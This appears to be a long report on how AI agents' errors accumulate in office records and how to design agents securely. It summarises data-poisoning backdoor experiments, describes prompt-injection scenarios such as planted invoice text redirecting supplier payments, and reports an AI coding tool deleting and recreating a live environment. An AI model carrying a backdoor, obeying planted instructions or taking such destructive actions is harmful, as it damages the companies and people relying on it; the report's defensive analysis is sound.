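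The models also had to repeat some tasks, because most environments had fewer than ten, and a model seems to do less new damage when it repeats an edit. When Laban and colleagues tested this on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 scored about 87 when it repeated the same round trip ten times, compared with 67 when the tasks varied. They suspect that the losses in the main experiment would have been greater if every task had been new. If so, the extrapolation would be less pessimistic for real work in which every edit is different.

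The losses slowed but did not stop. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the tenth. In a longer run of 100 edits, its score fell from 73 after 20 edits to 59 at the end. Neither the formula nor a short trial reliably predicts the loss over a long series of edits, so a company should test an agent over as many edits as it expects a document to go through.

### Rare large failures and spot checks

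A model may return a document almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. Laban and colleagues counted any drop of at least 10 points as a critical failure, and such failures account for about 80% of the total loss. This pattern isn't visible in the average scores, which fall smoothly, as if every edit did a little damage.

With GPT 5.4, 14% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip and 55% had at least one by the tenth. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 6.5% and 38%. The better models scored higher mostly because they had fewer critical failures and had them later, rather than because they made fewer small mistakes.

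This makes spot checks less reassuring than they seem. A manager who tries GPT 5.4 on one round trip has an 86% chance of seeing no critical failure, but more than half of the documents would suffer one within ten round trips. Checks on finished work can also miss damage. If 5% of documents are badly damaged, someone who opens ten at random has a 60% chance of finding none of the damaged ones. Reading more of those ten documents would not help much, because the damage is probably in documents nobody opened.

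Comparing every document with a trusted earlier copy should make large failures easier to find. For a ledger, ordinary software can check after each edit that the number of entries and the total amount have not changed unexpectedly. These checks take little computing time and cover every document. They would catch an edit that dropped 40 entries, but not one that moved an expense to the wrong category.

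That gap matters more with newer models. In weaker models such as GPT-4o, 70% to 73% of the damage came from missing content, which someone may notice because the document gets shorter. In the two Claude models, missing content accounted for only 22% to 27% of the damage, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A reader who sees a complete ledger has little reason to suspect that some amounts have changed.

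Asking another language model to compare two versions may not solve this. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how closely the edited documents matched the originals in meaning. For pairs of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from the specialised programs. Model judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the two versions looked alike. Companies therefore have good reason to write a small checking program for each type of record they edit often, although each program takes effort to write.

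### Limits of the study

Splitting and merging the same ledger ten times is a way to measure damage, not a normal office task. The results therefore make it hard to say how much damage a single ordinary edit would do. A low score doesn't show whether the model made its errors when splitting the ledger or when merging it, and a model can score well despite a poor split if the split is easy to undo. Another model reviewed a sample of the edits and judged that about one in six was only partly carried out, so the scores may be too generous.

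The test also excludes edits that cannot be reversed, such as shortening a report. It covers only instructions given in one message, and a user who noticed mistakes and asked for corrections would presumably prevent some of the damage. But the documents were short by office standards, and the experiments on size suggest that longer ones would have been damaged more.

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft Research addressed some of these points in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published on 15 May 2026. It calls the benchmark a stress test and puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, with less than 1% for Python. It adds that the test used simplified tools, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps, specialised tools and human oversight.

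This is a fair point, because few companies would let a model edit an important file 20 times without any check. But the post gives no data on how much these measures help, and Microsoft sells products that rely on them. A buyer can ask the vendor for results from a long series of edits on the buyer's own type of document.

The models in the study are also no longer the newest. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Current models may well do better, but nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for them. The trend is encouraging, but a score of 71.5 leaves much to improve, and the earlier gains do not show how fast the remaining damage will disappear.

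Newer benchmarks measure related skills. *DocOps* (2026) checks the edited file directly to see whether the model made the requested change and left the rest alone. This avoids the artificial round trip but does not measure what happens over many edits. *WordEval* (2026), which tests Word document editing, warns that high scores on its controlled tasks do not imply safe behaviour in long workflows.

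A model can also leave errors in a document by changing too little. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models carry a changed fact through a scientific manuscript. If the size of a dataset changes, a later sentence that calls it "large" may need to change too. Across 461 such indirect references in 89 manuscripts, the best system corrected about 70% and the weakest about 15%. A language model helped judge the answers, so these figures are approximate. An agent that updates an employee's department in one place could similarly leave old information elsewhere in the file.

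### Models misled by their own earlier mistakes

The independent-error formula can also be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep performing a very simple task. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge.

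Nearly all the models were almost perfect at the first step, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, the formula gives a 50% chance after 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen during the task.

Part of the reason was the growing amount of text in the model's input. To test whether the models' own mistakes also mattered, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models stayed more accurate in long conversations, but wrong answers still affected them. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because a language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a text full of errors is likely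 to continue with more.

"Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did much better. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current office products use such models, so self-conditioning may now be a smaller problem than it was in 2025. However, the experiment used simple addition, and this part of it covered only one family of thinking models.

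An agent that sorts 100 tickets in one session could be exposed to this effect because its earlier decisions stay in its input. With models that did not use thinking, removing the earlier history reduced the problem, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve it. A company can therefore start a new session for each ticket, which is easy because most tickets are unrelated.

New sessions would not protect a document that the agent edits repeatedly. In DELEGATE-52, every edit took place in a new session but started from the previous edit's output. If an early edit deletes the expense categories, a later task that depends on them becomes impossible.

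### Closing a company's books

Errors can accumulate in accounting because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. In 2025 the vendor Penrose tested whether language models could close the monthly books of a real software company, using a year of financial data and comparing the results with a certified accountant's work. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances for the first month were typically within 1% of the accountant's. The results got worse as the months went on.

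The effect of a 1% monthly error over a year depends on its direction. If a model overstated a balance by 1% of its original value every month, the error would reach 12% after a year. If the monthly errors were random, some would cancel out and the total would typically be about 3.5%. A repeated misunderstanding, such as treating annual subscriptions as income for a single month, produces errors that don't cancel.

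A test by another accounting vendor, DualEntry, supports the same conclusion. ERP News reported in April 2026 that models were over 90% accurate at classifying transactions and making journal entries, but did much worse at complex work such as the month-end close. At 90% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 entries are wrong. Both companies have a commercial interest in how accounting software compares, and Penrose's test covered only one business. The tests are useful as examples of how errors carry forward, but not as estimates of how often an accounting agent will fail.

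### When accumulated errors become a security problem

Wrong records become a security problem when people or other systems use them to decide who gets access, which computers need protection, or what happened during an incident. Most wrong records have nothing to do with security. The evidence so far shows that models damage records, but the link to security is inferred, because no published study seems to have measured how often such damage leads to a breach.

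**Access lists** record who may open which files and systems. An employee who wrongly loses access to a folder complains the same day, but one who wrongly gains access to the payroll files may never find out, or may have no reason to report it.

Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes a month in an access list, five that wrongly remove access and five that grant too much. Staff correct 90% of the wrongful removals each month but only 2% of the excess permissions. By the steady-state formula, the wrongful removals level off at about six and the excess permissions at 250. Nearly all the remaining errors therefore grant too much access, even though the agent makes both kinds of mistake equally often. An attacker who takes over an ordinary employee's account could then reach far more than the company intended.

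Asset inventories list an organisation's computers and the software on them. If an agent merges two similar entries, one machine disappears from the list. The machine keeps working, so nobody complains, but the security team may no longer know that it needs updates. If a flaw is later found in its software, the machine could stay exposed long after the company believes it has fixed every affected system.

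Audit logs record who did what and when. An agent that summarises or reformats them could change a time or combine two accounts with similar names. Investigators of a later break-in might then suspect the wrong person or miss the first day of the attack. Giving the agent a copy and keeping the original log where the agent cannot alter it avoids most of this risk.

The closest direct evidence comes from configuration files. Many companies keep server settings in text files, and software automatically applies any change to these files. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compares several ways for a model to change such a file. When models rewrote the whole file, the success rate ranged from 2.4% for the weakest to 97.6% for the strongest. When they wrote a list of line changes, strict software could apply almost none of them correctly, and some wrong changes went through without warning.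 When the model only named the setting and its new value, and an ordinary program made the change, the edit was correct every time.

That last result covers only the editing, since the program would apply a bad decision just as reliably as a good one. More tolerant software could also have applied more of the line changes. But the experiment shows that a company can prevent accidental changes to the rest of a file by having a program write the file instead of the model. This prevents faults, and it also removes a security risk if the setting next to the intended one controls which computers may connect to a server.

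Ordinary errors can also hide an attack. In the invoice example, about 248 records a month are wrong before the check. If an attacker changes the bank account in one supplier's record and the check catches it, the change is one of about 200 discrepancies that month. A clerk who has seen the agent make the other errors will probably correct the record without noticing that someone was able to change it.

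If the check misses the change and staff find 5% of standing errors each month, there is a 54% chance that nobody will find it within a year. Staff would probably notice the change sooner if it led to a fraudulent payment, but they might not if it only gave someone access. An attacker benefits when a company tolerates errors, so reducing ordinary mistakes also makes deliberate changes easier to notice, particularly in the fields that an attacker would want to alter.

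Errors also become harder to correct the longer they go unnoticed. If a record has been wrong for 20 months, every backup from that time contains the error, so the company has to find a copy from before the change or rebuild the record from the original documents. It can do neither if it has deleted the old backups and kept only the agent's version of the documents.

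## Tracing which critical processes depend on routine output

The same mistake can be harmless in one record and dangerous in another, depending on who or what later uses the record. An organisation can find out how much harm a mistake could cause by following an agent's output through every later use until it leads to a decision or a physical action. The team that runs the agent rarely knows all these uses, because other teams can start relying on a record without telling anyone.

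### A procedure for tracing

1. Describe exactly what the agent writes. "It manages the inventory" is too vague, whereas "it enters each computer's name, software version and owner" can be traced.
2. List every program, report and person that uses this output. Access logs reveal most of the programs. Exported spreadsheets leave little trace, so someone has to ask the teams that might have them.
3. For each user, find out what they do with the output and who relies on the result. Follow each link until it reaches a decision, such as refusing an application, or a physical action, such as stopping a pump.
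4. Look for an independent check along each chain.
5. Give the task the criticality of the most serious use that has no independent check.

A check is independent if it uses information that did not come from the agent's output. It must also be able to reveal the kind of error in question before harm occurs. A second report built from the same record is not independent, and neither is a review by a manager who sees only the agent's summary.

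Step 5 can give a dull task a very high rating because of one unlikely chain of events. The rating measures only how bad a failure could be, so a company still has to estimate how likely the failure is before deciding how much to spend on prevention. But because of the high rating, the company won't overlook the task.

### An asset inventory at a water company

Suppose a water company has 4,000 computers, 40 of which are servers that control its pumps. An agent reads tickets about new and retired machines, updates the asset inventory, and merges entries that look like duplicates. The trace might look like this:

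| User of the inventory | What it does | Worst result of an error | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Installs security updates on every listed machine | An attacker breaks into a control server that lacks an update, and the pumps stop | None |
| Vulnerability scanner | Scans every listed address for known flaws | The security team misses the flaw on that server | None, because the scanner gets its addresses from the inventory |
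| Monthly security report | Gives managers the share of machines that are up to date | Managers see no reason to investigate | None |
| Accounts department | Calculates depreciation | The annual accounts contain a wrong figure | A yearly count of the equipment |
| Help desk | Looks up an employee's laptop | A technician works on the wrong laptop | The employee notices |

Patching is the most serious use of the inventory that has no independent check. Tidying the inventory therefore gets the same rating as controlling the pumps, even though each edit is ordinary data entry.

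If the agent wrongly removes four machines, the patching software updates the remaining 3,996 and the monthly report shows 100%. The chance that at least one of the four is a control server is about 4%. If the agent removes another four every month and nobody restores any, 48 machines are missing after a year, and the chance rises to about 38%.

This calculation treats every machine as equally likely to disappear. Control servers may be at greater risk because companies often run them in pairs, so that one can take over if the other fails. The two usually have similar names and identical software, so an agent looking for duplicates would be likely to merge them.

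A wrong entry can also stop the pumps even without an attacker. If the agent labels a control server as an office computer, the patching software may install an update and restart the server in the middle of the day.

Each week, the company could compare the inventory with its network equipment's record of which addresses are sending traffic. This would reveal a missing server, but not one with the wrong label. The engineers who run the pumps could keep their own list of control servers to catch wrong labels. If staff can also operate the pumps by hand, the worst result is less serious and the company can lower the rating further.

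The same trace applies to deliberate attacks. An attacker who can file tickets might get a control server removed from the list by reporting it as retired, without accessing the server itself.

### Amazon's outages

A chain of this kind led to an outage at Amazon in 2026, according to the company. Responding to press reports that March, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The old wiki page affected one of the world's largest retailers, though few companies would consider such a page a critical system.

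Press reports suggest a wider problem. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the incidents. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that had begun months before, but the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*, the notes also mentioned AI tools for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

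Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. The second claim is compatible with the other account, because an "AI-assisted change" could be one an engineer made by hand on a tool's advice. But the accounts conflict over whether AI tools were involved once or repeatedly, and the public evidence doesn't settle that. The earlier document shows that someone at Amazon suspected a pattern. Its removal could have been a factual correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

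An earlier dispute concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit was hit by at least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that in December 2025 engineers let an AI coding tool, Kiro, change a system used by customers. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and called the claim of a second outage entirely false. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Kiro and the role could both have contributed if the role gave Kiro too many permissions. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might have been less likely to try.

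The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to review their spending, in one of 39 regions. The same mistake with a role that controlled data storage could have been far worse. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

### The argument about military bureaucracy

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that even office work with language models is dangerous in a military setting. Most of the paper is a survey of military AI, but one part makes an argument that can be set out in four steps:

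1. Language models produce likely text and have no built-in connection to the truth, so some of what they write is false.
2. Nearly all of them learn partly from the public internet, where hostile actors can plant "poisoned" data. A few hundred poisoned items can be enough to compromise a model.
3. Everyday bureaucracy has a large effect on military planning and decisions.
4. Using language models even for mundane back-office tasks is therefore highly risky.

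Ask Sage and iFinder illustrate the concern. Ask Sage offers US government employees help with coding, purchasing, compliance and data analysis, partly through agents that carry out tasks on their own. The German armed forces use iFinder, which searches an organisation's documents and generates text from them. Its maker, Intrafind, claims that iFinder cannot invent facts because it works from validated internal data.

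Wood and colleagues rightly reject that claim. A model can have an accurate document in its input and still summarise it wrongly. The wording of rules is especially easy to distort. A summary that changes "must" to "should" still reads well, but it turns an obligation into advice. In military law, a term may refer to a body of treaties and court decisions that a near-synonym does not.

They are much less worried about GAMECHANGER, an application that helps US defence staff search the Pentagon's policies. It uses a language model mainly to find documents rather than to write text. A reader who opens a policy sees its original wording, so the model cannot have altered a legal term.

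Retrieval can still omit a document, and the reader may have no way of knowing it exists. GAMECHANGER also identifies gaps, duplicates and conflicts between policies, which requires more interpretation than search. Wood and colleagues give no error rates for any of the three products, so their ranking is based on how the products work rather than on measured performance.

The first premise is true, but the conclusion depends on how often models are wrong, which the premise doesn't establish. A tool that misreads one document in ten and one that misreads one in 100,000 both lack a built-in connection to the truth.

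The third premise is also true of bureaucracy as a whole, but that doesn't make every bureaucratic task important. Ordering ammunition affects operations in a way that booking a meeting room usually does not. The argument must also show that a particular task's output reaches a serious decision unchecked, which a dependency trace can do. Otherwise, it supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody should assume a military office task is low-risk because it is dull.

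This weaker conclusion also fits better with the paper's main thesis that people should judge specific systems and uses instead of "AI" in general. The favourable verdict on GAMECHANGER follows that advice. If possible poisoning were enough to make any language model highly risky in a back office, GAMECHANGER would be highly risky too.

The number of military users makes tracing more urgent. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.7 million users since December 2025. The Pentagon promotes it for planning, logistics, purchasing and other routine work. The user count doesn't show how many decisions depend on the platform, but with so many users, some probably do.

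### What the poisoning experiments found

Wood and colleagues base their claim about a few hundred poisoned items on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead.

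They trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Every poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, so that the model would produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

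The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of all four sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The researchers also trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model further, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

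These results make poisoning look more practical than it did before, but they do not show that the models in office products are compromised:

- The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. Earlier work that Souly and colleagues cite argues that this is feasible, for example by editing Wikipedia.
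- After the initial training, developers train a model further to make it helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.
- Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Making an agent quietly change a supplier's bank details when it sees a trigger might take more documents. Souly and colleagues leave backdoors in agents to future research.

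The small size of the models tested is a weaker objection. Leading commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, but the number of documents needed did not grow with model size in the tests, and there is no obvious reason why it would in larger models.

Wood and colleagues describe virtually all language models as likely "at risk". That is defensible if it means that someone could have poisoned the models, but not if it means that someone has. Still, a buyer can't easily confirm that a model is clean, because a backdoor stays hidden in tests that don't contain its trigger.

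For most office systems, prompt injection is a more pressing danger than a backdoor, because an attacker who can get a trigger phrase into a ticket can also put ordinary instructions there, without having tampered with training data. A backdoor would be more useful where a filter blocks suspicious instructions, since a harmless-looking phrase might pass. The dependency trace is the same in both cases because it starts from a wrong output, whatever the cause.

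### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise interviews with asylum seekers, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The summary goes to an official who decides whether the person may stay, so an omission could contribute to sending someone back to danger.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots held between May and December 2024. Specialists read every summary before officials could use it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. Officials with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group, which implies an average of about 49 minutes instead of 72.

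Only 26 officials answered a survey after the first phase. About six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries they received, and fewer than half (42%) thought the summary contained the right amount of information. Some complained that it did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made it slower to check.

Sampled decisions were of similar quality in both groups, and none failed the quality review for a reason related to the tool. But the officials never saw the summaries that the specialists had removed, so the pilot tested the model together with a specialist's review. Its results do not show how decisions would turn out without that review. The Home Office also notes that the pilots were small and their offices were not representative.

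Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that the Home Office finished rolling out a related policy search tool in July 2025 and rolled out the summary tool in April 2026. Both tools use GPT-4o. Alsherif and Deen object that the tools write new text instead of only retrieving documents, and so may leave out facts that matter to a case. iFinder and GAMECHANGER differ in the same way.

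The main safeguard is the official who decides the case. Alex Norris, a minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that officials must read all the evidence for a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). If they do, the transcript is an independent check on the summary. But the tool is meant to save reading time, and the check weakens as officials skip more of the transcript.

The pilot doesn't show how much reading officials skip. They may have read everything and understood it faster, since many used the summary to refresh their memory of a case. None of those interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, though people may not notice when it does. The Home Office could test this by giving officials practice cases, some with a known omission in the summary, and counting how many omissions they catch.

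### Reviewing contracts for veterans' hospitals

In March 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was under pressure to cut spending. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program that used language models to find contracts the VA could do without. He finished the first version on his second day. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the code after showing it to half a dozen experts.

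The program performed two routine tasks. It extracted details such as each contract's number and value, and it labelled contracts "munchable" if they seemed unnecessary. It gave more than 2,000 contracts that label. But according to a companion article by ProPublica, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and its instructions did not define key terms such as "core medical/benefits".

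The model recorded more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Adding up the values would have raised suspicion, since a thousand contracts at that price would total $34 billion. The correct values were also in public databases, so the program could have looked them up instead of using a model to extract them.

ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another paid for blood sample analysis. This does not prove that the program caused the cancellations, because the VA was cancelling many contracts and did not publish its reasons. According to ProPublica, the VA put the total at nearly 600, and Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655.

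Lavingia and the VA both maintain that staff reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and Lavingia told ProPublica that VA staff corrected the errors. The value of that review depends on how staff did it, and there is no public record of that. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had little time to defend a contract. One recalled having just a few hours, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. If reviewers of the program's list worked under similar conditions, they could hardly have provided an independent check.

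### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

Many people would object to treating routine tasks as critical on the grounds that a critical process later uses their output. They would argue that an AI system that only prepares material for a person should face lighter rules than one that makes the decision. The European Union's AI Act adopts a version of this view.

The Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and justice. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

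Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing a decision. As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) sets out, the system must also meet at least one of four conditions. It must be intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data
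- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the style of a finished letter
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their performance at work. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a warning that this rule matters greatly for personnel and credit systems.

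According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the conditions for the exemption narrowly. A component loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system, including one made up of several agents, whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that a component can stay outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separable, does only procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

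According to Addleshaw Goddard, a system is also not exempt just because a person makes the final decision. The guidelines are not binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft on 12 November 2026.

The duties also now take effect later than first planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, originally August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, originally August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

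The Act's high-risk duties generally apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore run an AI system with serious consequences for years without having these duties.

### Whether form or use should decide

There is a good case for lighter rules. Almost any office tool eventually contributes to some important decision, and if all of them had to meet the strictest requirements, companies would spend their limited checking time on spelling correction and file conversion. A narrow task is also easier to test. Comparing a thousand extracted dates with the originals is much easier than establishing whether a thousand recommendations were sound.

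The VA program shows the weakness of judging a task by its form. It extracted values and sorted documents into groups, which are typical narrow procedural tasks, but the result was a list of contracts to cancel. Annex III would probably not cover this kind of program or the water company's inventory, even though errors in either could cause harm. Its listed uses do not include reviewing suppliers' contracts, and for critical infrastructure it covers only safety components.

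The Home Office's summaries would be harder to classify if the Act applied in the UK. Migration is an Annex III area, and summarising an asylum interview looks like preparation for an assessment. But a summary can influence the asylum decision by what it leaves out, and under the Commission's draft reading that influence could matter more than whether the task is called "preparatory".

Legislators have a practical reason to rely on intended purpose, because a vendor cannot know every way customers will use its product. The draft guidelines partly close the gap this leaves. If a vendor presents a product as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose can include high-risk uses, even if the terms of service contain a brief disclaimer. A customer who uses an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose can also take on the vendor's duties, such as an employer who buys a product to summarise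 meetings and then uses it to assess job interviews.

A deployer can see downstream uses of a task's output that a vendor cannot, and should rate the task by those uses because they determine how much harm an error would do. The form of the task, such as extraction or summarization, is more useful for deciding how to check the output. A program can compare an extracted contract value with a public database, but somebody has to check the summary of an asylum interview against the transcript, because no database holds the correct summary.

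Other teams can also start using an agent's output in new ways while the agent's task stays the same. A help-desk agent might at first categorize faults so that technicians can share the work. If the security team later uses those categories to decide which servers to repair first, a wrong category can leave a vulnerable server exposed. Only the security team knows about the new use, so the company needs a rule that anyone who starts using a record must tell its owner.

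## Limiting what the model can read and do

A company that knows which decisions depend on an agent's output can design the agent to limit the damage from planted text and ordinary mistakes. It should first decide whether the task needs a language model, then list what the agent would read and do, and break up the dangerous combinations. It can then restrict the agent's account, tools and outgoing channels in detail. Prompt instructions, model training and input filters are useful additions, but persistent attackers eventually get past them.

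An invoice agent at a manufacturing company might read the files that suppliers email to the accounts department, enter the invoices in the accounting system, and update a supplier's bank details when a file lists new ones. An attacker who plants one sentence in such a file could redirect every later payment for that supplier to their own account.

### Deciding whether the task needs a model

A conventional program can copy the amount from a marked field in a structured electronic invoice. It doesn't interpret sentences, so a planted instruction has no effect on it. Similarly, a drop-down menu on a ticket form can replace a model that guesses the category. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that conventional programs are faster and cheaper than a model.

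A model is more useful for scanned invoices, unusual layouts and free text. A developer can also use it only to write a program that reads one supplier's layout, then review the program and run it without the model.

Processing most invoices without a model reduces mistakes, but not necessarily the risk of attack. If 90% of invoices arrive in a structured format and a model reads the rest, an attacker will send a PDF. The company can prevent this only by refusing PDFs from suppliers who can send structured invoices.

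### Listing inputs, data and actions

The list for the invoice agent might look like this:

- Its inputs are invoice files and emails, which anyone can send, purchase orders, which employees write, and supplier records, which may contain text copied from earlier emails.
- It can see every supplier's prices, contacts and bank account.
- It can create invoice entries, change supplier records and reply to emails.

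The list should also include anything the surrounding software does automatically, such as loading images or previewing links, and any other agents the model can call.

The agent meets all three conditions for data theft because it can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. If replying were its only way to send data out, blocking replies would remove the third condition, but planted text could still cause the agent to change a bank account.

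### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case because it counts changes to a system as well as outgoing messages. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

A new session starts with an empty input. If an agent needs all three properties in the same session, Meta advises against letting it work unsupervised.

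Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, run it without private data, or have a person check any draft that isn't going to a trusted recipient. For the invoice agent, accepting files only from known suppliers would be a weak version of the first option, because a supplier may be dishonest or lose control of its mailbox. The second option is more promising because reading an invoice does not require access to the accounting system. One session can read the file, and a separate program can use the result.

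Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in its answers. A person may also approve a request without reading it, and some background tasks are hard to fit within the rule.

The rule has two further gaps that matter in office work. First, it applies to each session separately, so it can miss second-order injections, in which stored text takes effect in a later session. Meta suggests filtering by author for an internal coding agent, which works only if the record still shows who wrote the text. Second, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An agent that reads only a ticket and can only set its priority complies with the rule, but planted text could make it mark a security report as minor.

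### Restricting the account, tools and outgoing channels

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Least privilege therefore requires limiting what the agent can do once it has logged in. The invoice agent's account could be allowed to read open purchase orders and create draft invoice entries, but not to change supplier records. The database would then reject any attempt by the agent to change a supplier's bank account, regardless of what the model had read.

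An agent that acts for a customer or employee should have no more access than that person. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend this for a booking assistant. They expect no loss of usefulness, but the assistant remains vulnerable to instructions that other people have planted in calendar entries. It could avoid many of these by retrieving only free time slots, not event descriptions.

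Each tool should do one narrow thing. A tool that lists one supplier's open orders is safer than one that runs any database query. Developers can also hard-code some of a tool's settings. If a ticket agent's reply tool always sends replies to the address on the employee's record, an attacker cannot use planted text to redirect them.

Narrow tools can still be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only find and move files. Planted text could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The folders the assistant can reach therefore matter as much as the commands it can use.

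Outgoing connections should be off by default, with exceptions for the addresses the task needs. The network should enforce this block as well as the chat window, because Salesforce's address filter missed some addresses that browsers accepted. A coding agent can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains no live passwords and can reach only approved package sources. This is less convenient for developers, particularly when they need new documentation or a new package. A sandbox also does not stop an agent from including confidential data in an answer it is allowed to give.

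Finally, administrators should check whether default settings let the agent call others, as ServiceNow's did.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that prevent outsiders' text from triggering harmful actions. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible. They apply the patterns to ten example systems but do not measure how well the resulting designs work.

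In the **action-selector** pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A help-desk version could send a password reset link to the address on file, show a guide or pass the ticket to a technician. Text stored in other records cannot influence the model because it never reads them. But the model cannot diagnose a fault or handle a request that nobody anticipated, so the pattern suits simple, frequent IT tickets. The person who writes the ticket can still steer the model towards any action on the list, so it would be unsafe to include one that sends a reset link to a new address, as Meta's support assistant did.

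**Context minimisation** removes the requester's words once the model has used them. Suppose a customer asks for a price and adds text designed to obtain a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the software deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the query result alone. The customer can still influence the query but not the wording of the reply. Because the model no longer has the original message when it replies, it may miss part of the question. The pattern suits customer service tickets with factual answers.

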